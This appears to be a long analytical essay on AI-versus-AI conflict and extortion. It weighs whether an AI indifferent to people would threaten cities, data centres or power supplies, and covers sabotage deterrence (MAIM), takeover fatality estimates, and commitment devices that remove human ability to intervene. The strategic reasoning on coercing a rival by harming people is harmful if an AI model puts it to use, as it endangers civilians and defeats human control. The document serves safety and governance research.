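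In wars between states, each side has some reason to spare the other's civilians, because the other could retaliate against its own. Goldstein observes that AI systems may have no civilians, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Similarly, if bargaining fails and an AI that protects humans fights one that is indifferent to them, the indifferent AI gets no equivalent benefit from sparing people.

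Failures to coordinate, like the clashing demands for 50% and 80% in the doomsday-device example, are harder to remove. Better proof of commitments doesn't help if each side must commit before it knows the other's demand. Clifton warns that modest improvements in credibility could even make matters worse by encouraging more agents to commit to threats. Agents could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on a fallback procedure for incompatible demands.

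Clifton also considers cases in which one party is no worse off for fighting. A purely spiteful agent might prefer fighting to any settlement, and an unforgiving one might rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept less than it wanted. Clifton thinks these extreme cases are quite unlikely at first sight. Milder versions matter more, because even a little spite makes up for part of what an agent loses by fighting and narrows the range of acceptable deals.

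DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but rejects several of the usual arguments for being confident of this. Much may depend on which abilities AI systems gain first. Clifton suggests that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect a rival's inner workings or build a successor bound to keep a treaty. Even a system that could make itself more transparent might hesitate if doing so took time and let a rival get ahead. During this early period, AI systems might be little better than people at avoiding fights that neither side wants.

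## The view that compute, energy and territory are better targets

According to the third view, threats against people are possible and might sometimes work, but an AI system would usually get more by threatening the chips its rival runs on, the electricity that powers them, or the sites that house them. This might be true even of an indifferent AI that could credibly threaten a city. Most of the arguments for this view come from writing about rivalry between states, so applying them to AI systems is reasoning by analogy.

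### Four reasons to threaten machines

Every AI system needs chips, cooling and a steady supply of power, whether it protects humans or is indifferent to them. Christiano, who listed human fragility as an advantage for unaligned AI, also remarked that values implemented in machines may be a liability, because machines rely on complex infrastructure. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what a hostile state could attack: labs, chip factories, data centres, power stations, transmission lines and the AI models themselves. Some of these attacks would need very little investment. A threat against people would influence only a target that values them or depends on their work.

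Threatening compute, energy or territory helps a threatener that doesn't know what its target values, though perhaps less than it seems. In the city example, the threatener stood to gain 10 and lose 1, so it needed only a one in eleven chance of success. If it thought there was a 40% chance that the target cared about people, and that such a target would probably give in, threatening the city would still be worthwhile. Being able to threaten these resources matters more to a human-protecting AI whose opponent is indifferent to people, since machines may be the only thing that opponent would mind losing.

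The threatener can also gain by capturing machines, whereas it gains nothing by harming the city. Suppose it could spend 3 on an attack and capture machines worth 5 to it. After a refusal, it would gain 2 by attacking and nothing by backing down, so the target should believe the threat even without a commitment. If the attack would leave the target 15 worse off, counting the machines wrecked and captured, the target is better off handing over the 10.

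But an AI that can profit from an attack after a refusal may also profit from one after the target complies, when the target's compliance has given it more computing capacity to attack with. The target may therefore see little point in complying. The threatener may also see little point in making a demand, like the agents in Anthropic's experiment that simply locked their rivals out. The chance to seize resources therefore makes an attack more likely without always making a threat more useful.

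An attacker can steal some of what it wants without a battle. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a thief can copy them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model this way if it wanted to.

Losing machines also makes the target less able to resist. If the indifferent AI destroys half of the human-protecting AI's machines, its rival has less capacity to plan, defend itself or strike back. Harming the city leaves all those machines intact and gives the human-protecting AI a strong reason to use them. Scholars of war call the first kind of attack denial and the second punishment, and they have long compared how well each has worked.

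*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of a nuclear standoff that shows why this matters. The attacker wins a prize if its first strike destroys the other side's ability to retaliate, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage D. It also pays an upfront cost I either way. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

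V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With an upfront cost of 5 and retaliation that would do damage of 100, the results are:

| Chance that the strike prevents retaliation | Smallest prize worth striking for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 950 |
| 50% | 110 |
| 90% | about 17 |

Attacking the target's machines raises π, but attacking people does not change it. The figures are invented, and the model assumes that a successful strike wins the whole prize, which an attack on one data centre might not do.

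Finally, a threatener can damage machines in steps and sometimes reverse the damage. For example, it could cut the power to a data centre for an hour and then restore it. It could also attack people in steps, by harming those in one district before threatening the rest of the city, but it could not reverse any deaths.

Carrying out a small part of a threat can make the rest easier to believe. Suppose the threatener demands 10 and threatens machines worth 40 to the target. The target should comply if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 25%. If it puts the chance at only 10%, it will refuse. The threatener might then disable a tenth of the machines for a day, losing little by doing so, and the target might raise its estimate. But the demonstration also warns the target and gives it some time to move its work elsewhere.

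### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a form of deterrence in which any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

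The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it could dominate the others if it kept control, and might endanger everyone if it didn't. Rival states would therefore prefer to stop the project early, and they have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They add that most labs have remarkably lax security, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

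Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder. It begins with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. At the top are broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. A state can back down at any rung. Hendrycks has suggested that one red line justifying sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

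The strongest objection is that the threat gives the other state too little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. In terms of Baumann's model, if the programme is worth 100, the state loses 100 whether it complies or refuses, even if sabotage is certain to happen and succeed. A state that sees any chance of escaping sabotage should therefore carry on.

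*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI programme, because developers can resume training from a saved version of the model. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck centrifuges, which probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. It also reports that its author has never seen sabotage halt AI development in war games about an AI race. If the state would lose 30 from a delay and 100 from stopping, it should continue even if it is sure of being attacked. To change that, its rivals would have to threaten something else worth more than 70 to it. The essay concludes that MAIM would therefore have to rely on punishment through attacks on non-AI assets, which carries a much greater risk of escalation.

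Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation when it is a form of preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Even if a state ignored the threat, sabotage could slow its progress, and protecting its data centres would use resources it could have spent on research. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it gives the threat a smaller role. It also fits the model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), in which the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

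Other critics doubt that a state could or would carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so fear of escalation might deter the sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states that can't see each other's work clearly could miss a real advance or sabotage a harmless project.

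### What carries over from states to AI systems

Rehman's objection applies here too, because it depends only on what the target would lose. Suppose the indifferent AI demands a block of chips worth 10. Threatening to destroy that block gains it nothing, since the target would lose the chips either way. If it instead threatens machines worth 100, including that block, the target should comply when it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. The threatener must therefore be able to damage much more than it asks for. A threat against people avoids this problem, because the people are separate from the chips.

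The argument that sabotage only causes delay applies less well to conflicts between AI systems. A state can replace a lost data centre, but an AI system that exists only in that data centre might not survive. For a system with copies elsewhere, the same attack might be a minor inconvenience. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that a standoff over sabotage stays stable only while rivals can see and reach each other's projects. Rivals can probably do both while advanced training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. An AI system may already be harder to find than the projects MAIM is meant to stop, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

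States also restrain each other in a way that AI systems might not. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear powers already hold each other's populations hostage, and that new ways of harming a rival's population would only add to this. An AI that is indifferent to humans and one that protects them would not both be restrained by threats to people. But both need machines, so a standoff over data centres would be much more like the one between states.

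### Why people might still be the stronger lever

That symmetry is a disadvantage for the indifferent AI. If it threatens its rival's data centres, the rival can threaten its data centres in return, but the rival gains nothing by threatening people the AI doesn't care about. A supporter of the first view could therefore accept that machines matter to both sides and still expect an indifferent AI to prefer threatening people, because only it can use that threat effectively.

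Computing is also easier to protect than a population. An AI system can keep copies of its weights in several countries, spread its work over many sites and put some of its hardware in fortified buildings. People can take shelter or leave a city, but they can't be restored from a copy if they are killed. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure as part of a national strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

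These defences have limits. Mueller notes that the owner must pay for most of them in advance, and that protecting some weak points may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. An attack that takes few enough resources may be worth trying even when it will probably fail. A copy of an AI system's weights is also useless without chips to run it on, so a system could survive an attack and still lose most of its power to act.

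The first view's reply is stronger if the target values people more than its own survival. Suppose, as before, that the human-protecting AI counts harm to the city as a loss of 10,000, and the loss of all its machines as 1,000. To avoid either loss, it should give up at most the size of that loss multiplied by the chance that the threat is real.

| Threat | Loss to the target | Chance that the threat is real | Most the target should give up |
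|---|---|---|---|
| To harm the city | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| To harm the city | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| To attack all its machines | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

With these invented figures, a threat against machines has to be ten times as believable as a threat against people to win as much. The third view holds that the ratio could easily be higher than ten, because the threatener can gain enough from attacking machines to make the attack worthwhile in itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the target values people and partly about how likely it thinks the threatener is to harm them for no gain.

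The figure of 1,000 may also be too low, because losing all its machines could leave the city defenceless against its rival. Carlsmith's parent might dismiss the security guard to save the child, but would then have nobody to protect the child from later threats. If the target reasons this way, it will fight almost as hard for its machines as for the people they protect.

A threatener may not have to choose between targeting a rival's resources and targeting people. Cutting the power to a data centre could also cut it to hospitals and water pumps. Hendrycks and colleagues include power plants among the possible targets of sabotage, and they advise states to build data centres away from cities so that a strike on one would endanger fewer people. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to limit such harm. It could threaten to black out a whole region, which would disable its rival's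 machines and harm people the rival might care about. This threat would be easier to believe than one against the people alone, because carrying it out would help the threatener in a fight.

A human-protecting AI could threaten its rival's power supply only if it was willing to risk the same harm to people or could find a way to avoid it. An indifferent AI that understood this might deliberately build its data centres in the middle of cities.

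## What carrying out the threat would cost an indifferent AI

In the city example, the threatener could gain 10 from a successful threat and would lose 1 by harming the city. That loss of 1 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the threatener always follows through after a refusal, a loss of 0.01 would make the threat worth trying with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, while a loss of 500 would require a 98% chance. Nobody has measured the real loss. Economic models and forecasts give some idea of what it would include, and reports on today's data centres show how much AI systems still depend on people.

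### Costs that come before a refusal

Announcing a threat takes almost no effort, but it reveals to the target that it has an enemy, what the enemy wants and roughly what the enemy can do. Other agents may learn the same and become warier of dealing with the AI that made the threat.

The threatener also has to acquire the means of harming the city. An AI that already runs some of the city's infrastructure may need little more, but one that starts from nothing has to use hardware, energy and time, and it risks discovery while it prepares. Backing down after a refusal won't recover these resources, so they matter to whether the threat is worth preparing but not to whether to carry it out. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann remarks that extortion would be less attractive if preparing for it took a lot of resources. He adds that this could also lead threateners to make larger threats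 and demands, presumably because they would need to gain more to make up for the resources they used.

Holding people under threat becomes harder over time. The threatener has to keep its means of attack working and out of the target's reach, and meanwhile people can leave. If a tenth of those remaining left the city each week, fewer than half would still be there after seven weeks.

The threatener bears all of these costs even if the target complies. The *execution cost*, by contrast, covers only what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat after a refusal.

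### What the attack would use up or damage

An attack uses up some of the AI's resources, such as machines, energy and secret access to other systems. The AI usually loses that access once the systems' owners notice an intrusion. How much these losses matter depends mainly on how many resources the AI has. They would matter somewhat less if robots could replace lost equipment without human help.

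The attack might also damage the AI's own infrastructure, since its data centres may share a power grid, water supply and communication lines with the city. Data centres are vulnerable even without an attack. According to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), rapid swings in the power they draw are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected, and could also make power grids less stable. Donnellan (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, lists falling grid reliability among operators' current problems. An AI that disrupted a region's electricity could therefore easily disable itself. It could avoid most of this loss by using separate power supplies and distant sites. If it still needed human technicians, any damage would take longer to repair.

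Carrying out the threat also destroys the thing threatened, which the AI could otherwise have used to back further demands. If the city could have supported two more demands, each with a 40% chance of bringing in 10, harming it would forfeit an expected 8. The loss is much smaller if there are plenty of other cities to threaten, and Baumann notes that carrying out one threat makes later ones more credible. The loss would not necessarily shrink as AI systems became less dependent on people, because an AI with no other use for people could still use them as hostages as long as some powerful system cared about them.

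### How much AI systems still need people

At present, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself as well. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* makes this argument about transformative AI (TAI), because AI systems need electricity from power plants that people run. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has turned the idea into a forecasting milestone called self-sufficiency, which an AI population reaches when it could maintain its own hardware and keep making copies of itself after every human had died. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that until AI systems reach that point, they would destroy themselves by killing everyone.

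Recent reports suggest that data centres still depend on human workers. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describes how data centre projects are raising wages for skilled trades and worsening a shortage of construction workers. *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) warns that a lack of skilled labour could slow the building of data centres despite billions in funding. Finished sites also need staff, and more than half of respondents to the Uptime Institute's survey (2026) had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open positions. Workers are also needed to replace the batteries and generators that wear out early.

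These reports show that the industry can't find enough workers, but not how long a data centre would keep running without any, which matters more to an AI considering an attack.

AI's dependence on people may be greatest in chip-making. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Mines, power lines and fibre-optic cables also need people on site for jobs that machines can't do.

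Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of about fifty years and some chance that it never happens. He doubts that humanoid robots will soon match human hands, or be reliable enough and cheap enough to repair. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is poor control software, which could improve quickly, and expects AI systems to learn the undocumented skills through training or trial and error. Until AI is self-sufficient, it might direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of workers might then be enough, along with millions of robots, while Lee thinks it might take tens of millions of people.

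But an AI that still needs humanity might easily manage without some cities. Harming a city whose workers maintain unique chip-making machines could cripple the AI's own supply of hardware, while it might lose very little by harming a city with no such industry. AI's present dependence on humans therefore protects some people more than others, and an AI making threats could target those it needs least.

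The loss would be larger if people elsewhere stopped cooperating. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligent AI that gives human welfare no weight but wants zinc, which people produce. In one version, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish and has only one chance to take what it wants. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves. This leaves no extra zinc to steal, so the AI, if it is patient enough, pays them in advance to produce more. Survivors of an attack on one city might withhold their labour in the same way, although workers in many countries would have to act together.

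In another version, the AI faces people repeatedly and can choose between taking everything at once and taking a regular share. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the means or the will to produce, and T what it gets in each period by taking a share. If δ is the value it places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now, it prefers the regular share when

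δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60 (invented figures), the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. An AI fighting a rival may have less reason to be patient, because income in ten years is worth little to a system that may not survive the month.

Thompson also argues that people could stay useful to an AI that is better than them at everything. The AI might have better uses for its processing power than digging up zinc, so it would gain by leaving that to people. This is comparative advantage, and it assumes that the people are there anyway. If they occupy land and use energy that would produce more with robots, the AI gains by replacing them. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this argument on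 the grounds that people are almost never the most efficient solution to any problem. Comparative advantage didn't save most working horses when cars arrived. The argument is fairly convincing for a mature superintelligence that can build whatever it needs. It applies less to the period before that, when two AI systems might already be in conflict while still relying on human electricians.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

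An AI that no longer needs people might gain something by getting rid of them. Researchers have tried to estimate this gain while debating what would happen to humanity if misaligned AI systems seized power.

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could use living things as fuel, and if it enclosed the sun to collect energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might compete with it. Paul Christiano replied that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow its growth, but he thought the delay would be more like a month than a year.

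Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could therefore save most of them from this expansion, and he puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%. He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, with a 25% chance of extinction, partly because killing people might help an AI win or keep power.

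Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a sacrifice being small is not in itself a reason to make it. He calculates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean an AI giving up about 0.45 billionths of its income, and compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Arnault could afford it but wouldn't send the money. The dispute with Greenblatt is mostly about whether an AI would care slightly about people, or whether somebody else would compensate it for keeping them alive. A strictly indifferent AI that nobody compensated would take the Earth's sunlight even for so small a gain.

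These estimates suggest a limit on what a dominant AI could gain from the harm itself. If that gain were larger than all the costs, the AI would harm the city whatever the target did. But even minor retaliation would outweigh a gain of a billionth.

An AI in conflict with an equal may have more to gain from speed. Christiano observed that going a few days faster makes almost no difference to what AI systems can reach in total, but could let one of them take a much larger share from the others. He thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt also makes an exception for AI systems in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow down. Suppose two rivals divide a resource according to who reaches it first. If one of them spares people for a month, the delay might make it lose half of its share, even though the two together would lose almost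 nothing. Harming people could then leave it better off, and a threat to do so would be easier to believe.

Christiano also lists among the main dangers that a weak AI might make threats and carry them out to get people to back down. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might kill people to carry out its own threat, or accept payment to carry out another system's. He considers this and other active motives for killing people unlikely, and gives all of them together about an 8% chance of causing many deaths. These are rough guesses about a world that AI already controls, so they are weak evidence of how often threats would occur in an earlier conflict.

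### Retaliation and lost cooperation

Retaliation could easily be the largest part of the execution cost. Baumann illustrates its effect by returning to Alice, who demands $1,000 from Bob, and giving Bob a button of his own. It destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, the calculation changes as follows (Baumann allows Bob's money to go below zero):

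| | Without Bob's button | With Bob's button |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Alice of carrying out her threat | $500 | $2,500 |
| Harm to Bob if she does | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Threat ratio (harm to Bob divided by cost to Alice) | 20 | 4.4 |
| Alice gains on average if the chance that Bob pays is above | 33% | 71% |
| Bob should pay if he puts the chance of execution above | 10% | 9% |

The last row illustrates that counterthreats work by discouraging Alice from making the threat. Once she has made it, Bob has slightly more reason to pay than before, because retaliating would add to his own losses.

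Bob's threat to press his button also has to be believable. After Alice has destroyed his money, pressing it would cost him another $1,000 and bring nothing back, so backward induction implies that he wouldn't press it, just as it implies that she wouldn't carry out her threat. Baumann thinks it may be psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, though this may not be true of an AI. An AI that protects humans would have a more practical reason to retaliate if destroying its enemy's machines would protect the next city. But preparing to retaliate is risky, because other agents may be unable to tell a planned counterthreat from a planned threat.

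States might retaliate too. In the simplest version of Thompson's model, a government can punish an AI that steals zinc, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing, or cutting off its internet access. The government does this only if punishing the AI would leave people better off than letting the theft pass, and an AI that expects punishment prefers to trade. Thompson extends this reasoning to blackmail. The harm to a city would presumably be large enough to justify a very expensive response. But the government in Thompson's model also recovers the stolen zinc. Since punishment can't bring back the dead, a government would need another motive to retaliate for an attack on a city, such as preventing a second one.

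This part of the cost would fall as AI systems became less dependent on people, because some of a state's power over them comes from the workers who keep the electricity on and repair the machines. It would fall much further if an AI became stronger than any state. Thompson concludes that people would then have no reason to attempt punishment, since the AI could undo or avoid it. An AI could reach either condition first. It might hide its copies too well for any government to find while still needing human technicians, or have fully automated factories that were still easy to bomb.

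Other AI systems could retaliate even after people had lost the power to do so. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that shared values affect whether they would. If several powerful systems care about people, an attack on a city harms something they all value, and any of them might respond. But each would prefer that the others do the retaliating, so they might do less than if they had agreed on a joint response in advance. A coalition that reliably punished extortion would have much the same effect as Bob's button. Baumann notes in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that societies already do something similar by making extortion a crime.

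Apart from retaliation, the threatener might lose future cooperation. The target is unlikely to trade with it again, and others may avoid it. Baumann expects threats to damage a threatener's reputation in most cases, but acknowledges that they can improve it, as when a mafia member gains authority by carrying them out. Other indifferent AI systems wouldn't object to the deaths, and might conclude that the threatener keeps its word. That is useful in a trading partner, but here it is also a reason to avoid it. This loss of cooperation need not shrink as AI systems become less dependent on people, because by then most of the partners an AI could lose might be other AI systems.

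### When the threat is worth making

The effect of these costs depends on how likely the target is to comply and how likely the threatener is to follow through if it doesn't. Take a new example with larger stakes, in which the threatener gains 50 if the target complies. Let q be the chance of compliance, e the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal, and C the execution cost. Leaving aside the costs that come before a refusal, the threat pays on average if

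q × 50 > (1 − q) × e × C

Suppose the attack itself costs the threatener 1, and retaliation would cost it another 200.

| Chance of execution after a refusal | Execution cost | Threat pays if the chance of compliance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 100% | 201 | 80% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 201 | 29% |

If nobody retaliates, the threat is worth trying against almost any target. The first view, that an AI loses little by threatening people, is about this case. If someone would retaliate, an AI that always carries out its threats needs to be fairly sure that a threat will succeed before making it. Indifference to people doesn't change the 200, because that figure is made up of losses the AI does care about.

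The costs of preparing the threat and holding the city under it can be added to the right-hand side of the formula, since the threatener incurs them whatever the target does. If they total 10, the threshold in the last row rises from 29% to 43%.

### Leaving the harm to chance

The table also shows that a threatener can greatly reduce its own expected loss by making it less certain that it will carry out the threat, provided that the target still has enough reason to comply. Suppose the target values the people at 1,000 and would lose 50 by complying. It should then comply if it sees more than a 5% chance that the harm will follow a refusal. A 10% chance is enough, because the target's expected loss from refusing is then 100. Certainty would raise that loss to 1,000, but it would also make the threatener's own expected loss from a refusal ten times as large.

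The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The threatener creates a risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control. During the Cold War, a superpower might have hesitated to threaten nuclear war over a limited dispute, since starting one would have been suicidal and the threat hard to believe. It could more plausibly enter a confrontation that might escalate into one. In the city example, the indifferent AI might interfere with systems the city depends on in a way that has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

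A random device that the AI could override would be no more convincing than a promise, because the AI would back down after a refusal.

The threatener can also expect to lose less by threatening a small chance of harming the whole city than by threatening certain harm to fewer people. Suppose the AI threatens certain harm to one tenth of the city. The target's expected loss from refusing is again 100. But governments might respond to the deaths of a tenth of a city almost as forcefully as to the deaths of everyone in it. If the threatener still loses 200 from retaliation, it needs an 80% chance of compliance, compared with 29% when it threatens a one in ten chance of harming the whole city.

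The saving would be smaller if others punished the AI for running the risk, whether or not harm followed. Suppose half of the retaliation comes as soon as the AI starts to run the risk after a refusal, and the other half only if the city is harmed. The threshold then rises from 29% to 69%. A less certain threat may also be less persuasive. If the target mistakes a 10% chance of harm for 4%, it will refuse, but it would have to make a much larger error to refuse a threat that was certain.

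A threatener can also build up the risk gradually. Suppose each day of the confrontation carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The target's expected loss from one day is 20, so it should hold out if it expects the AI to stop the next morning. Over three days the chance reaches almost 6% and the expected loss about 59, so the target should give in at once if it expects the confrontation to last that long. Another day is worth the risk to the threatener if it sees more than about a 7% chance that the target will give in that day. Each side therefore has a reason to continue if it thinks the other is about to stop.

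A lower risk of retaliation could also encourage more threats. A threatener that would never accept certain retaliation might accept a 10% risk of it several times. If it made ten such threats against different cities and all were refused, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65%.

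## Whether an AI could bind itself to carry out a threat and prove it

A target can ignore a threat if it knows that the threatener would do better to back down after a refusal. The threatener can change that with a commitment, a step taken beforehand that makes it certain or likely to cause the harm after a refusal, even against its own interest. The target also has to see the commitment, because an AI that secretly bound itself to harm the city would risk having to do it and gain nothing in return.

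*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates commitments that an agent can make alone from those that need other parties' consent, and unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. An unconditional commitment that an agent makes alone may be the easiest kind, but it doesn't work as a threat, because the target has no reason to comply if the AI will harm a city whatever the target does. A threat has to depend on what the target does, so whatever carries it out must be able to tell compliance from refusal.

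### Making the harm follow a refusal

A threatener that expects to make more threats can carry out this one to build a reputation. In the city example, it gains 10 if the target complies and loses 1 by harming the city. If harming the city raised the next target's chance of complying by more than 10 percentage points, the expected gain from that next threat would exceed the loss. Retaliation makes this much harder. In the earlier example with retaliation, the threatener gains 50 if the target complies and loses 201 by carrying out the threat. A 20-point rise in the chance of compliance would add an expected 10 per threat, so the threatener would need 21 further threats to make up the loss.

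Reputation also depends on an open-ended future. If everyone knows which threat will be the last, that threat is not credible. Carrying out the one before it therefore builds no useful reputation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier threat. If an AI can rewrite itself, its record shows what an earlier version did, and a target may doubt that the present version would do the same.

An AI with no future dealings to protect could still bind itself by handing control of the attack to an automatic mechanism that acts if the target hasn't complied by a deadline, and then giving up its own power to stop it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that when people delegate to AI in this way, the commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives them a reason to remove human control. When the threatener is an AI, the AI itself must be unable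 to intervene. That could be hard to prove, because an AI capable of threatening a city is probably good at breaking into other systems, including one it built. A mechanism that nobody can stop may also act by mistake, and one such mistake could set off other agents' commitments.

A threatener can also make it expensive for itself to back down. Suppose it puts a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that makes payments automatically, and loses the deposit if it spares the city after a refusal. With a deposit worth 5, backing down costs 5 and harming the city costs 1, so the threatener would carry out the threat. But the target could refuse the demand for 10 and then offer slightly more than 4 in return for backing down, which both would prefer to the harm. To keep the target from settling for less than the original demand, the deposit has to be worth more than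 11. If retaliation raised the cost of harming the city to 201, the deposit would have to be worth more than 211. The contract would also need a reliable report of what happened to the city.

The threatener could instead change its own goals. If it came to dislike an unpunished refusal by more than 1, it would prefer to harm the city after a refusal. Judged by its current goals, the change could be worthwhile, because a target that saw it would comply and the threatener would never act on its new desire for revenge. Anger works roughly this way in people. It can make them hurt themselves to punish someone else, and it usually shows in their faces. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda notes that AI systems lack such evolved signals.

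The target has to be able to see that the threatener's goals have changed, and the threatener would do even better if it could fake the change. It could announce a new desire for revenge while keeping its old goals, or plant hidden code that would later restore them. A careful target would look for both, but present AI systems don't store their goals in a line of code that a rival could check. According to the agenda, advanced systems will probably have to show what they want mainly through what they do.

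### Programs that read each other

Readable code might get around these difficulties, because the target could inspect the commitment directly. Game theorists study this with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Most of the research concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the simplest solution, a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program.

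A threat against the city takes two lines:

- **Threatener's program:** if the target refuses, harm the city; otherwise leave it alone.
- **Target's program:** if the threatener's program will harm the city after a refusal, comply; otherwise refuse.

The target's program reads the first line, finds that harm will follow a refusal, and complies. The threatener gains 10 and nobody in the city is harmed. The backward induction argument that the threat is empty no longer applies, because the threatener has no decision left to make after a refusal.

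Suppose instead that the target submits a program that refuses to give in, no matter what code it reads. A threatener that reads this program should submit one that leaves such a target alone. The code is as visible as before, but now the threatener backs down. The table shows the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

| | Target complies if harm would follow a refusal | Target always refuses |
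|---|---|---|
| **Threatener harms the city after any refusal** | +10, −10 | −1, −10,000 |
| **Threatener does the same, but makes no threat to a target that always refuses** | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Two of these pairs are stable, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own program. In the upper left, the target gives in, while in the lower right, the threatener leaves the target alone. Transparency is complete in both, so it can't determine which one occurs.

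The threatener's second program never does worse than its first against a given opponent, and it does better against a target that always refuses. So the only reason to submit the first is to influence the target's choice of program. A commenter on *Research priorities for preventing threats* described how a threatener might try to do this by committing to the threat without reading the target's code, whether or not the target has already bound itself to refuse.

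Programs that read each other can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose one program threatens only if it predicts compliance, and the other complies only if it predicts harm. A threat followed by compliance fits both rules, and so does no threat at all. Glass (2026) describes the same difficulty in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* for two strategies that each share only if the other would.

Logicians have designed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two such programs play each other, both find the proof and cooperate, provided the limit on proof length is generous enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step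 of a proof. But both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the threat game, the two stable pairs suit different players, and proving that a pair would be reached does not make both players prefer it.

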